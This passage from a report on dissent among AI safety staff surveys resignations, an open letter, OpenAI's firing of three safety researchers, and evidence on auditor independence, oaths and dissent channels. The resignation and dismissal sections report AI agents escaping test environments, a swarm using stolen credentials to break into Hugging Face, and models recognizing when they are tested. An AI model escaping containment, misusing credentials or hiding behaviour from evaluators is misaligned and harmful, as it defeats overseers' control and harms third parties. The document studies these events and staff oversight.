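A condition about the company's conduct is harder to write. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and a reader asked him how anyone would recognize it. Another commenter on Carlsmith's post quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. Karnofsky said that as head of an AI company, he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell what the model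 wanted, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish, for example whether it would lead governments or other companies to act.

The most difficult decisions will probably be of this uncertain kind, and someone who wants to continue can nearly always argue that a pause would achieve little. A researcher would commit herself more firmly by naming an event that outsiders can observe, such as a release before the promised tests are complete, and by giving the note to someone outside the company who owns no shares in it. If the event occurs and she stays, she may still be right, because her condition may have been a poor one, but she would have to explain that to the person who holds the note.

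## Resignations, dismissals and open letters at AI developers

Some people who leave frontier developers publish their reasons. Their letters and essays are the most visible evidence of dissent among AI staff, but it is easy to read too much into them. The writers have already decided to leave, they want to persuade readers, and many cannot discuss confidential work.

What they wrote can still be compared with the table of predictions for moral distress, moral injury and reasoned disagreement. A writer may describe a compromise of their own or a betrayal by leaders, as in moral injury. Another may say that the company blocked an action they thought was right, as in moral distress. Others think the company has misjudged a risk, as in reasoned disagreement. These categories describe statements and cannot be used to diagnose the people who made them. Ethical fading has no category here, because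 people who have stopped noticing a problem would not resign over it.

### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, the same week that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, left. The two had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for quite some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team, but Leike described the team as "struggling for compute," according to Lawfare.

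Leike's resignation is the clearest case of blocked action among those described here. He knew what he wanted to do and argued with leadership for a long time, but by his account his team did not get the means to do it. If OpenAI broke its pledge on computing power, the case also involves betrayal. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) in August that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work.) He thought the group had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. Besides Leike and Sutskever, Fortune named eight people who had left, including the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman.

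That October, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported the exit of Miles Brundage, whose team had advised on how OpenAI and society should prepare for advanced AI. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish. He also wanted to be less biased, because he found it hard to be impartial about an organization while working there every day. With this second reason, he was trying to protect his judgment from the kind of conflict of interest that the auditor experiments examined, which fits none of the four categories.

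### Four resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, posted the resignation letter he had shared with his colleagues on February 9, 2026. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he was proud of his work and had achieved what he hoped to at the company. He warned of several connected crises, of which AI was only one, and planned to write and to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that he did not specify why he was leaving.

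Sharma nevertheless came closer than the other writers to discussing ethical fading. He wrote that people often found it difficult to let "our values govern our actions." He had seen this in himself, in society at large, and at the company, where people constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most." Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) quotes the passage.

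Own compromise is the closest category, but Sharma's case fits it only loosely. He described being under pressure but did not say that he had given in to it, and he identified no decision he regretted. According to the table, people injured by their own acts will also avoid the subject, whereas Sharma raised it in public. In the letter, he mentioned his efforts to help Anthropic live by its values through internal transparency mechanisms. Global News quotes no reply from the company.

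Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week with a New York Times essay against advertising in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that ads based on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody can yet understand or prevent. OpenAI said it would label ads and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. According to Tech Brew (2026), Hitzig expected OpenAI to abandon such pledges because it was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called ads a "last resort" in 2024, but the week before Hitzig resigned, he defended them as a way to keep access free.

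Hitzig's disagreement with OpenAI was mainly about the risk that the company would drift. She predicted that money would weaken its pledges. She also wrote that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer," and called this a slow realization. That sentence could reflect a sense of betrayal or a conclusion that the job was no longer the one she had accepted.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September attracted much more attention. Nolan dates his announcement to a Monday, but *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) dates it to the Tuesday. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes."

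Coxon's concerns about Anthropic were largely about the future. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because developers under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process." He also thought that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. He decided to leave because of this pressure and because models are becoming harder to monitor and recognize when someone is testing them. These are disagreements about risk. The Axios interview includes no compromise of his own and no internal proposal that managers rejected. He gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving but still holds equity in OpenAI, and his warning could only reduce the value of that stake.

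Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press's request for comment. Two of Anthropic's safety leads publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning, and on September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) reported that Coxon welcomed this as a "substantial step" toward what he had asked for. His reaction fits the prediction that reasoned disagreement eases when someone answers it well, though he had not finished campaigning. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he would testify to the city council in October at its speaker's request.

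Coxon may not have changed Amodei's mind. Amodei had signed a letter in July asking for the means to slow AI development, and models from both companies had broken out of test environments that summer.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic in early October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error." Robinson argued that this method no longer works now that AI is more capable, and cited the company's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

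Robinson's disagreement with OpenAI was about how much care the risk requires. He called his colleagues smart, hardworking people who "try to make good choices," and blamed the sprint from one launch to the next rather than their motives. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). His explanation resembles Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster, in which conscientious engineers worked within a process that led to the disaster.

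OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that models would not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests. Shelving the launch counts against any claim that OpenAI ignores its safety staff, but it is a weaker answer to Robinson, because a company can catch one unsafe model and still have too few layers of protection against the next mistake.

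| Writer | Work | Closest category | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Head of alignment | Blocked action | May also involve betrayal, if OpenAI broke its pledge |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Led safeguards research | Own compromise | Describes pressure but no particular act |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Research scientist | Disagreement about risk | Also disappointed in what the company had become |
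| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Model training | Disagreement about risk | Accuses both companies of acting irresponsibly |
| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Led safety transparency | Disagreement about risk | A "broken" culture could include blocked objections |

Disagreement about risk is the most common category, but this may partly reflect what people are able to publish. A writer can argue that a company is moving too fast without revealing secrets, but describing a blocked action in detail would require saying which test executives cut or which finding they overruled, and that is probably confidential. Admitting one's own compromises is also embarrassing and invites blame. Public statements therefore probably understate both distress and guilt. Five statements are a very small sample, and another reader could reasonably classify some differently.

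### The letter that executives also signed

The largest public expression of concern in 2026 came from current employees of frontier AI companies, who released the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July. It warns that once AI systems automate AI research, their abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. Competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

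Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the open letter's signers want governments to have the option to stop or slow AI development later, but are not calling for either now. The letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28 and 1,171 shortly afterwards. In September, Nolan put the number at more than 1,300.

Amodei signed, as did four other Anthropic cofounders: Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. The signers from OpenAI included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

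An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed. At some companies, declining may even have been more awkward than signing. The signature is therefore weak evidence of whether the same person would oppose a decision by their own employer. The signers were also asking something of a government, so they did not have to tell a colleague that a project was unsafe or ask their manager to postpone a launch.

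In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly criticize them over risks. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which shows how differently people behave when their employer is the target. A letter from 1,300 people asking their own companies to delay a particular model would be much stronger evidence that staff are willing to object.

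The July letter can still make later objections easier. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A researcher who privately worries about the pace of development now knows that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors have said something similar. If her chief scientist signed, she can cite the letter when she asks for more testing time, and others will find it harder to dismiss her as eccentric.

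Of the first 1,171 signers, 76 (about 6 percent) added a personal comment to the shared text. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion." Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, feared that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. Commenting under one's own name takes more nerve than signing, but both criticized the race in general rather than their own managers.

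### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that they were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust essential to its work.

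Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident the company disclosed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

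The three replied on October 8 with a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied that they had leaked information for a press article about models that are harder to monitor. They said they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They gave a separate account of each case:

- One had been the technical contact for METR. This researcher was told in person, and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. The letter argues that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while it was under way.
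- Another had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.
- The third was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that this researcher consulted managers, executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

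OpenAI said the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune but did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

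OpenAI has not disclosed which information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It may have good reasons for withholding these details, including the privacy of the people it fired. But without them, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach or used a minor one to remove people who worked closely with its critics. The three cases may also have different explanations. As with the bank examiner whom the New York Fed dismissed, a comparison with colleagues would help. If researchers outside the safety team had shared similar material and kept their jobs, OpenAI's account would be much harder to believe.

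Korbak and colleagues also wrote that, until the week of their dismissal, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. This testimony is favorable to OpenAI, even though they had good reason to be angry with the company. But they also have an interest in describing the old rules as permissive, since their defense is that they followed the norms of the time. Of all the statements here, their complaint that OpenAI now fires people for conduct it recently considered normal comes closest to describing betrayal by leadership. Yet they urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission, which suggests they had not lost all trust in it.

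The dismissals could discourage dissent even if they were justified. A researcher who remains at OpenAI knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over their handling of information but does not know what they did. To be safe, she may stop calling METR with questions she is allowed to ask. Clear written rules about contact with outside evaluators, which the three asked for, would help her whoever was right about the firings. Nobody has measured whether staff have become more cautious. The letter also raised a more specific concern, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR. That had not happened by mid-November, when the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

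### Why headlines are a poor measure of attrition

If twelve safety researchers publicly resign from a developer in one year, newspapers might print the same twelve stories whether its safety team has 40 members or 400. Twelve resignations would be 30 percent of the smaller team, which would suggest a serious problem, but only 3 percent of the larger one, which would be low for almost any employer.

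The twelve also include only people whose departures became news. If another 28 left the larger team without a public statement, its true attrition would be 10 percent, more than three times the rate calculated from news reports. Those who left quietly may have been content and wanted a change, or they may have been too tired or too bound by confidentiality to explain why they left.

Press coverage depends on more than the number of people who leave. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had made similar warnings at least four times since 2023. Coxon's post differed mainly in its reach, with more than 115 million views in two days. A burst of stories may therefore reflect greater public interest rather than a higher rate of departures.

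News stories can also mislead anyone counting these departures. ABC News called Coxon a former safety researcher, although he worked on training. The headline on Huamani's article implied that he had been at Anthropic for three years. When Sharma and Hitzig resigned, some outlets grouped them with cofounders who had recently left the AI developer xAI. But two of those cofounders had just posted friendly farewells, according to Tech Brew, and did not present their exits as protests about safety.

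Many researchers who leave one developer go to work for another. After OpenAI, Leike went to Anthropic, and Schulman went to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines. Because both stayed in the field, their departures are evidence about whether OpenAI can keep its critics, but not about whether people are giving up on safety work. A researcher who joins a rival has usually rejected a particular employer and still accepts the case for working at the frontier.

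Very little data on retention exists, and developers do not routinely publish figures for their safety teams. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. These figures cover all staff and predate the events of 2026, but they are still useful as a baseline. If a third of OpenAI's employees leave within two years, it would be unremarkable for a third of its safety researchers to do the same.

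Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate is well above that baseline, because it implies that 14 of about 30 people left within months. However, it comes from a former employee who had lost confidence in the company, and it depends on whom he counted as AGI safety staff. It also compares the group's size at two dates, so the actual number of departures would be higher if OpenAI hired new researchers in the meantime, and lower if some of the 14 only moved to another team.

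A developer could settle much of this by publishing how many safety staff it had at the start of the year, how many joined, how many left and where they went. The same figures for its other engineers would show whether safety staff leave unusually often.

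## Trials of independent payment, rotation and oaths

A developer that found its safety staff leaving unusually often could pay them differently, rotate them between jobs or ask them to swear an oath. Researchers have studied similar measures in other industries by comparing people who worked under a new rule with people who did not.

Independent payment changes a person's stake in the answer, and rotation limits her relationship with the people she judges. A second measurement gives her a reference point other than the result her client wants. An oath or a training course draws her attention to duties she might otherwise not think about.

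### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and reports the results to the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor.

That system required auditors to have technical qualifications, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify firms for false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, although the work cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

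Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. The rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not dismiss that auditor. This broke the relationship in which leniency brought repeat business.
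- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They no longer had a financial stake in pleasing the plant, and the fee covered the cost of the work.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks provided a reference point for judging each auditor's numbers.
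- In the second year, auditors also had a stake in being right. The half whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. In the table, which compares the two systems, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal maximum, and the particles are those in boiler smoke.

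| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

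Audit firms that worked at both kinds of plant reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the reform did not work just by attracting more honest firms. It also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, because a firm that measured accurately at one plant could have done so at another. Deliberate misreporting is a different problem from ethical fading or the sincere bias found in laboratory studies of auditors, so a reform that stops people from inventing numbers may do less for a safety researcher who believes her own lenient reading of a test.

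### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and capping these readings shrank the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. However, the researchers had good reason to think the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had violated the limits before.

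The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator applied penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Plants seem to have cut pollution only where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. At an AI developer whose leaders are free to reject the safety staff's advice, more accurate reports might likewise change very little.

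### Which part did the work?

The trial does not show how much each new rule contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules together and had too few plants to test them separately. They also doubt that some of the rules would work alone. Without back-checks, a plant could pay its auditor on the side for a good report. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Even a randomly assigned auditor would skip measurements if the fee did not cover them.

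Some results hint at the effects of individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at plants under these rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors were first paid for accuracy. The researchers interpret this as more accurate reporting, but the change applied to every auditor in the new system at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they now thought a check could happen anywhere.

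A two-year trial is too short to show whether back-checkers would eventually start colluding with auditors. The regulator still adopted much of the design. In 2015 it issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The new scheme also includes a predetermined fee and rechecking by experts, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*. The adoption shows that a regulator was willing to make such a system permanent, but not that the gains lasted.

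### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies, which rate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, moved away from independent payment when they began to charge the organizations they judge. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it started to charge the issuers of the bonds. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's ratings before and after the switch with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. They used Moody's as a benchmark because it had started to charge issuers four years earlier.

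While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

Bias from the new stake and better information could both have contributed to the higher ratings. An agency that works for the issuer may learn more about it, so its higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. Later research supports the better-information explanation. After the change, agencies that charged issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to those that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits. An AI developer's staff also know more about its models than outsiders do, so a more reassuring report from them could likewise be better informed.

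Changing who pays can also introduce a different bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) gives preliminary evidence from an experiment in which raters favored the interests of their investor clients. This bias was weaker when the company's investors were more sophisticated. If a rival or a campaign group funded tests of a developer's model, the testers might similarly be biased toward finding danger.

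Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison within a single rating agency, a setting closer to that of safety staff. A business-oriented team rated complex debt products, and another team monitored the ratings. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Some distance from the commercial side may therefore help even when everyone has the same employer, though the teams may also have differed in other ways, such as in what they knew.

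### Rotating auditors

Some countries limit how long an accounting firm may audit the same company. Auditors who know they must leave have less reason to keep the client happy and less time to grow close to its managers. A new auditor may also question a practice that the previous one had come to accept.

The results of audit firm rotation are disappointing. Zanella's *The Dark Side of the Audit Firm Rotation Rule* describes research on Italy, where rotation raised fees and did not seem to improve audit quality. In the Netherlands, many people affected by the rule, including auditors, have come to support it, but errors are more likely in a firm's first year auditing a company. Audit firms there also give large companies a discount in that year, which may make the problem worse.

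Lost expertise is the obvious explanation for first-year errors, and a short term may also discourage auditors from acquiring it. In Italy an audit firm must leave a client after nine years, and the partner in charge must leave after seven. If the first partner serves the full seven years, the successor has only two. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) predicts that a partner with the shorter term will put less effort into learning about the client.

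The evidence does not rule out benefits from rotation, but results vary with the country, the measure of quality, and whether the whole firm or only the partner must change. Rotation also leaves auditors with a financial stake, because the company usually still chooses and pays the next firm. Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, yet 29% of readings in the trial's comparison group were falsely reassuring. An auditor who must leave one plant needs another client, and other plants may prefer someone known to be lenient.

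### The Dutch bankers' oath

Since 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to take an oath that includes a promise to make the customer's interests central. Because nearly all bankers have sworn it, researchers have no good comparison group. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, therefore tested whether reminding bankers of the oath changes what they do.

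Fifty-one people posing as customers visited 201 branches of two large banks. Each said they wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and were considering a loan, but had €12,000 in savings with no other plans for it. A widely used Dutch calculator recommended keeping about €3,800 in reserve, so they could pay from savings and a loan would mainly benefit the bank. Some customers first asked about the purpose of the oath. Others remarked that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients, and asked how this one protected its customers' interests. Each group visited 67 advisers.

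| What the customer asked first | Advisers who recommended the loan more strongly than the savings |
|---|---|
| Neither question | 46.3% |
| How the bank protects customers' interests | 35.8% |
| What the oath is for | 29.9% |

Only the question about the oath made a statistically significant difference, of about 16 percentage points. Weitzel and Kirchler conclude that the oath is probably more than a reminder of customers' interests. This conclusion is weak because the results for the two questions differ by only four advisers (24 and 20 out of 67). The average strength of the advice hardly changed. The clearest shift was toward neutral advice, which rose from 4.5% of visits to 17.9%.

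The question about the oath may have reminded advisers of their duty, or it may have changed their incentives by making them expect a complaint. When Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 finance professionals to choose the most likely explanation, about 48% chose a moral obligation or a reminder, and 30% chose the threat of a complaint. The actual risk was small, as the body that enforces the oath ruled on only 21 cases in 2019, among about 87,000 bank employees.

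The oath may have little force without a reminder. DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) cites research in which two-thirds of financial staff who had sworn it did not feel bound by it. The trial also measured only one conversation, averaging about ten minutes, so it is unknown whether the adviser treated the next customer any better.

*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, using an online game in which players could make money by evading tax. Ten oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect.

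This does not contradict the failed studies of early signatures, because both groups in those studies signed a declaration. But participants in the oath study swore just before they played, whereas an employee may swear on her first day and face a difficult decision five years later. Recognizing tax evasion in a game is also easier than knowing whether an ambiguous test result means a model is too dangerous to release.

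### Ethics training

Evidence on training is thinner. In *Essays on the Behavioral Economics of Social Preferences and Bounded Rationality*, Harms tested an ethics program for bank advisers in a randomized experiment with mystery shoppers, who pose as customers to assess a service. One scenario resembled the car loan. According to Weitzel and Kirchler, the advisers gave a substantial amount of unethical advice, and the program had no detectable effect on it.

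Training and reminders both act on attention, but a course often takes place long before the decision, while the question about the oath came minutes before it, from the person whose money was at stake. That could explain why the results differed, although two studies are not enough to be sure. The studies give a safety team some reason to prefer asking a question in the meeting where people sign the report over holding an annual ethics course.

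### Back-checks at an AI developer

None of these studies involved AI developers, so applying their findings to AI developers is an inference. To copy the Gujarat reform, several developers could pay into a common fund. An outside body would assign testers to models at random and pay them from the fund, at the same rate whatever they found.

A developer could not do this with its own staff, who already have an employer. But it could pay them without shares or launch bonuses and have someone outside the product side decide their promotions. They would then have less to gain from a reassuring answer, though their relationship with the company would stay mostly intact.

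Back-checks are easier to copy. Suppose a safety team runs 50 tests on a new model, and outsiders then repeat ten chosen at random. If the team has shaded the results of five tests, the outsiders have about a 69% chance of repeating at least one of them, but if it has shaded only one, the chance is 20%. A developer worried about one decisive result should therefore have outsiders repeat that test every time and choose only the others at random.

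Differences between two measurements are harder to interpret for AI models than they were in the Gujarat audits. A back-checker in Gujarat used the same standard equipment as the auditor, so a large difference between their readings was suspicious. With an AI model, a less skilled back-checker may fail to draw out an ability that the safety team found, and a rule that rewards agreement would then penalize the team for being thorough. To avoid this, a developer could treat the highest credible score as the model's ability and investigate cases where the back-checker's score is higher than its own.

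Paying testers for accuracy is also difficult, because a prediction that a release will not lead to a catastrophe usually can't be checked until it is too late. The developer could only reward testers for agreeing with each other, which might teach them to give the expected answer. In the laboratory studies of auditors, paying for accuracy also failed to remove the bias of people who had taken a side.

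Few outsiders have the skill or the access to do the checking. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and engineering colleges could repeat their work. Far fewer people could test whether a frontier model helps with biological weapons, and many of them have worked at a frontier developer or may want to. Random assignment would also soon pair the same testers and developers again because there are so few of each, so a tester would still have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, may solve the access problem but not the shortage of skilled people.

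Rotation would make that shortage worse. A team that has only two virologists and moves one of them every two years regularly loses half its virology expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay longer than a year when a client takes a lot of work to learn about, as a frontier model surely does. A developer could keep the specialists who run the tests in place and rotate only the person who decides whether the results cross a threshold. A newcomer with no attachment to the last release might be more likely to compare the score with the written limit. But she would depend on the specialists to explain what the score means, and could end up adopting their view.

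An oath, or a question about one, would take almost no time or money. But the Dutch advisers heard the question only once, unexpectedly, from someone they took for a customer. A safety team would hear it before every launch, and it could become a formality, like the statements that US Army officers sign. The people whom a dangerous model could harm would also be absent, so someone would have to ask on their behalf.

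A developer could test whether asking reviewers about their duty to the public helps. Each release involves dozens of separate judgments about test results, and the developer could have an outsider ask the question before a random half of them. It would then send all the test results to independent experts who do not know when the question was asked. If the question works, the reviewers' conclusions should be closer to the experts' when it was asked than when it was not. Repeating the trial over several launches would show whether the effect wears off.

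## Track records of dissent channels and staff support programs

A researcher who believes a safety report is wrong needs someone who has to answer her objection, and if she is overruled, she may need help living with the decision. Nuclear regulators, diplomats, space engineers and pilots have for decades had formal ways to object or report problems, and many hospitals run programs for staff troubled by ethical conflicts at work.

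The evidence about these programs is much weaker than evidence from a trial like the one in Gujarat. Nobody has given a random half of an agency's offices a dissent channel and compared their decisions with the rest. Most of the evidence comes from agencies' reviews of their own programs, small surveys, and cases that dissenters or their critics chose to publicize. Disputes that colleagues settle informally leave no record, so an unused channel may mean that staff are afraid to use it or that they don't need it. Hospitals have produced a few controlled studies, but many of their results also rely on self-reports.

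### Formal objections at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its differing professional opinions program in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Employees and contractors can use it to challenge an established technical, legal or policy position. Under an NRC (2023) directive, they should normally talk to their managers first. If that fails, a panel of experts who were not involved in the issue reviews the objection, and the person objecting can suggest panel members. A senior manager then decides and has to give reasons. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the agency's top career official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

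The directive forbids reprisals and bars managers from holding an objection against anyone in a performance review. Employees get working time to write their objections, and those who want to stay anonymous can ask a manager to file for them. Employees whose objections fail still have to carry out the decision.

Since 2006, staff have also been able to object to draft documents through the NRC's non-concurrence process. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that staff did so almost 15 times a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with about three differing professional opinions a year. Non-concurrence involves less work, and staff may think that a manager will change a draft more readily than a published position.

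Most of the NRC's reviews of differing professional opinions between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. The target later became 135 business days, or about six months. In March 2026 the NRC cut it to between 11 and 21 business days, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each objection by its importance to safety, and reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. The NRC says reviews will be just as thorough. It had tried the new approach on two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average, but their speed does not show whether the answers were right.

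Speed would matter at a frontier AI developer because, under the NRC's old target, a lab might release its next model before it had answered an objection to the last one. But a reviewer with 11 days may also feel the deadline pressure that led to the objection. The NRC shortened its reviews while rewriting many of its rules to speed up licensing. In a September 2026 letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for every formal objection staff had filed against those changes, along with management's responses.

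### How often objections change a decision

The NRC has not published a complete count of successful objections. For its *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), a panel read all 47 objections that staff had filed since 1994 and recommended awards for two people whose objections had changed and improved regulatory decisions. That is about 4% of the total, but the true share could be higher because the panel was looking for people who had not yet been recognized, and six others already had been.

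In a later assessment, the NRC (2006) reported that it had accepted nine objections since revising the program in 2004. It had closed two of them by the end of 2005, and both led to better procedures, even though the panel in one case ruled against the objector. That panel upheld the original safety review of pipe supports at a nuclear plant but recommended that inspectors look at the issue again.

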